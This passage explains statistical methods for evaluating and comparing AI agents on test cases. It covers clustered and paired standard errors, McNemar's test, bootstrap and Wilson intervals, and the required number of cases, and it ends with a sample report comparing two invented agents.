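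The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each case and then use only these averages. If s is their standard deviation, the standard error of the score is s / √n. Clustered standard errors extend this to groups of any size. The tester subtracts the overall average from each of the M results, adds up the deviations within each group (or cluster), and calculates

√(D₁² + … + D_G²) / M

where D₁ to D_G are the totals for the G groups. Positive and negative deviations cancel within a group whose results are unrelated, but add up in a group that passes or fails together.

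Test cases can also come in groups. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Agent tests have similar groups, such as cases that involve the same website or phone app. An agent that can't use an app's menu may fail every case that involves that app.

Which groups matter depends on the claim. D'Oro and colleagues treat their 15 phone apps as fixed and only the tasks within them as a sample, so their intervals apply to new tasks in those apps but not to new apps.

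### Comparing two agents on the same cases

Agents tend to find the same cases hard, so comparing two agents case by case removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. The tester subtracts agent Y's average from agent X's on each case and calculates the standard error of these differences.

Suppose X and Y each have a standard error of 4.0 points for new cases, as in the table above. If they attempted different cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 4.0 × √2, or 5.7 points. If they attempted the same cases and their case averages have a correlation of 0.75, pairing the results by case halves this standard error to 4.0 × √(2 × (1 − 0.75)), or 2.8 points, with no extra runs.

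Pairing also makes repeats more useful, because most of the remaining noise is often run-to-run variation. Wang found this to be typical across many pairs of models. On HumanEval's programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or repeats. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

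Wang's rule of thumb is that when two agents have run each case only once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to that of one agent's score, √(S(1 − S) / n), where S is the score and n is the number of cases. For two agents that score about 80% on 500 cases, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than 3.5 points could easily be luck.

Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a difference Δ with the same 80% chance:

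n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + (σ_X² + σ_Y²) / T) / Δ²

Here σ_X² and σ_Y² are the agents' within-case variances, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from case to case. In Miller's main example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 cases. Miller uses 1/9 for ω², but the example's assumptions (success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which lowers the number of cases to 727. Miller also assumes no variation between runs, which is unrealistic for agents.

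The following table uses within-case variances of 0.10 and an ω² of 0.06, which match the example of X and Y.

| Runs per case | Cases needed to detect 5 points | Total runs per agent | Cases needed to detect 2 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 816 | 816 | 5,096 |
| 3 | 398 | 1,194 | 2,483 |
| 10 | 251 | 2,510 | 1,568 |

Repeating each case reduces the number of cases a comparison needs but increases the total number of runs. Nine runs of a 500-case test may show that X is 2 points better on those cases, but showing the same difference on such work in general would take well over a thousand cases.

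If each agent has run each case once, the tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the agents' results differ. Suppose X passes 62 of 100 cases, including 14 that Y fails, and Y passes 55, including 7 that X fails. If the agents were equally good, each of these 21 cases would be like a coin toss, with X and Y equally likely to be the one that passed. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 happens in 19% of sets of 21 tosses, so the 7-point lead is weak evidence that X is better.

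With several runs per case, a bootstrap that resamples cases is more flexible. The tester draws n cases at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats, keeps all of both agents' runs on each case drawn, and calculates the difference between the agents. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used this method with 10,000 draws. When the researchers ran the same agent twice on a set of retail tasks, three days apart, the difference was 0.00 points with an interval from −6.98 to +7.27. They therefore treat differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

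*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune machine-learning models, also resamples tasks. It warns that for agents with only one run per task, the intervals don't cover variation between runs. That is too cautious, because each result already includes the random variation of its run, so resampling tasks captures both kinds of variation. The tester just can't tell how much comes from each. Resampling would still miss anything that affected all the tasks at once, such as a slow server on the day of the test.

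### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Many agent tests have too few cases for this approximation to be accurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with fewer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found similar shortfalls below 50 cases, even for success rates near 50%.

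The interval is worst near 0 and 100%, where the Wilson interval is much better. With z = 1.96 and a score of S on n cases, its limits are

(S + z² / 2n ± z√(S(1 − S) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 passed | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 passed | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates those probabilities with the results. Their main simulations give the Bayesian method some advantage because they draw the true success rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the usual interval.

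The Wilson interval assumes independent results, so it suits one run per case, or many runs of a single case, but not repeated runs of a whole test. Resampling is also less accurate on small tests. In a simulation based on *DMAIC-Bench*, resampled 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the t distribution, which uses a larger multiplier than 1.96 when there are few cases, contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

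No method can make up for a very small sample. The invented agent's full success rate over cases A to D was 58%, and its four case averages give a standard error of 21 points. With four cases, the t multiplier is 3.18, so the interval is 58% plus or minus 67 points, which includes every possible success rate.

### Testing only on cases of middling difficulty

Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better, so leaving them out can save money. Ndzomga tried this on eight agent tests, keeping only tasks that earlier agents had passed in 30% to 70% of attempts. This kept 373 of 1,006 tasks across seven of the tests, but only four of 65 in the eighth, SciCode.

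Agents ranked in close to the same order on the selected tasks as on the full tests. The average rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.95 for agents not used in choosing the tasks, and 0.93 when their scaffold was also new. Random selections of the same size averaged 0.82 and sometimes fell to 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks gave only 0.64.

A high rank correlation is easier to reach when agents differ widely, and it doesn't show that the shorter test can separate two close competitors. With new scaffolds, even the best selection method for each test ordered about one in ten pairs of agents wrongly. These were probably mostly close pairs, which most need careful comparison.

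A pass rate of 50% is also ambiguous. If half of the agents always pass the task, it is ideal for telling them apart, but if every agent passes it half the time, it mostly adds noise. Most of the tests had only one run per agent and task, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

The shorter test also loses information that the full one provides:

- Its score can't stand in for the full score. Even with the best selection method for each test, predictions of the full score explained only 54% to 90% of the differences between agents.
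- It can't show that a new agent fails easy tasks or has begun to solve ones that none could solve before.
- The chosen tasks are no longer a random sample, so the formulas for new cases don't apply to them.
- A large jump in ability can turn middling tasks into easy ones.

The method also needs full results from at least 5 to 10 agents before it can start. Ndzomga recommends publishing only rankings from the shorter test and occasionally running the full one to check them.

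### A model report

A margin of error is of little use if readers don't know what it covers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), to state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Miller also recommends reporting the number of cases and groups, the paired difference, and the correlation between the models' scores.

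Here is how a tester might report the comparison of X and Y, using invented numbers.

*Agents X and Y use the same scaffold and settings but different models. Each attempted the same 100 airline cases 10 times, in alternating runs over five days. Each case has its own database. A program graded the final state. We chose the cases, the number of runs and full success as the main measure before testing. No cases or runs were left out, and runs that reached the 10-minute limit count as failures. Brackets show 95% intervals, paired by case.*

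| | X | Y | Difference on these cases | Difference on new cases |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Full success rate | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.0 points (1.2 to 6.8) | 4.0 points (−1.6 to 9.6) |
| Case average | 71.0% | 68.0% | 3.0 points (0.9 to 5.1) | 3.0 points (−1.4 to 7.4) |
| Standard deviation of full success, one run of the test | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | – | – |
| Standard error of full success | – | – | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
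| Difference in full success with an 80% chance of detection | – | – | 4.0 points | 7.9 points |
| ICC | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Cases passed in all 10 runs | 25 | 22 | – | – |
| Cases never passed | 22 | 25 | – | – |
| Runs stopped by the time limit | 12 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 | – | – |
| Mean cost of a run | $0.90 | $0.75 | – | – |
| Cost per success | $1.73 | $1.56 | – | – |
| Median elapsed time | 95 s | 88 s | – | – |
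| 95th percentile of elapsed time | 240 s | 215 s | – | – |

*The agents' case averages for full success have a correlation of 0.75.*

The interval for the same 100 cases is entirely above zero, so X is better than Y on those cases. The interval for new cases includes zero, so X's lead might not hold on other airline work. Running the same cases more times would hardly change that. If the true difference is 4 points, the tester would need about 390 cases with 10 runs each, or about 1,270 with one run each, for an 80% chance of detecting it.
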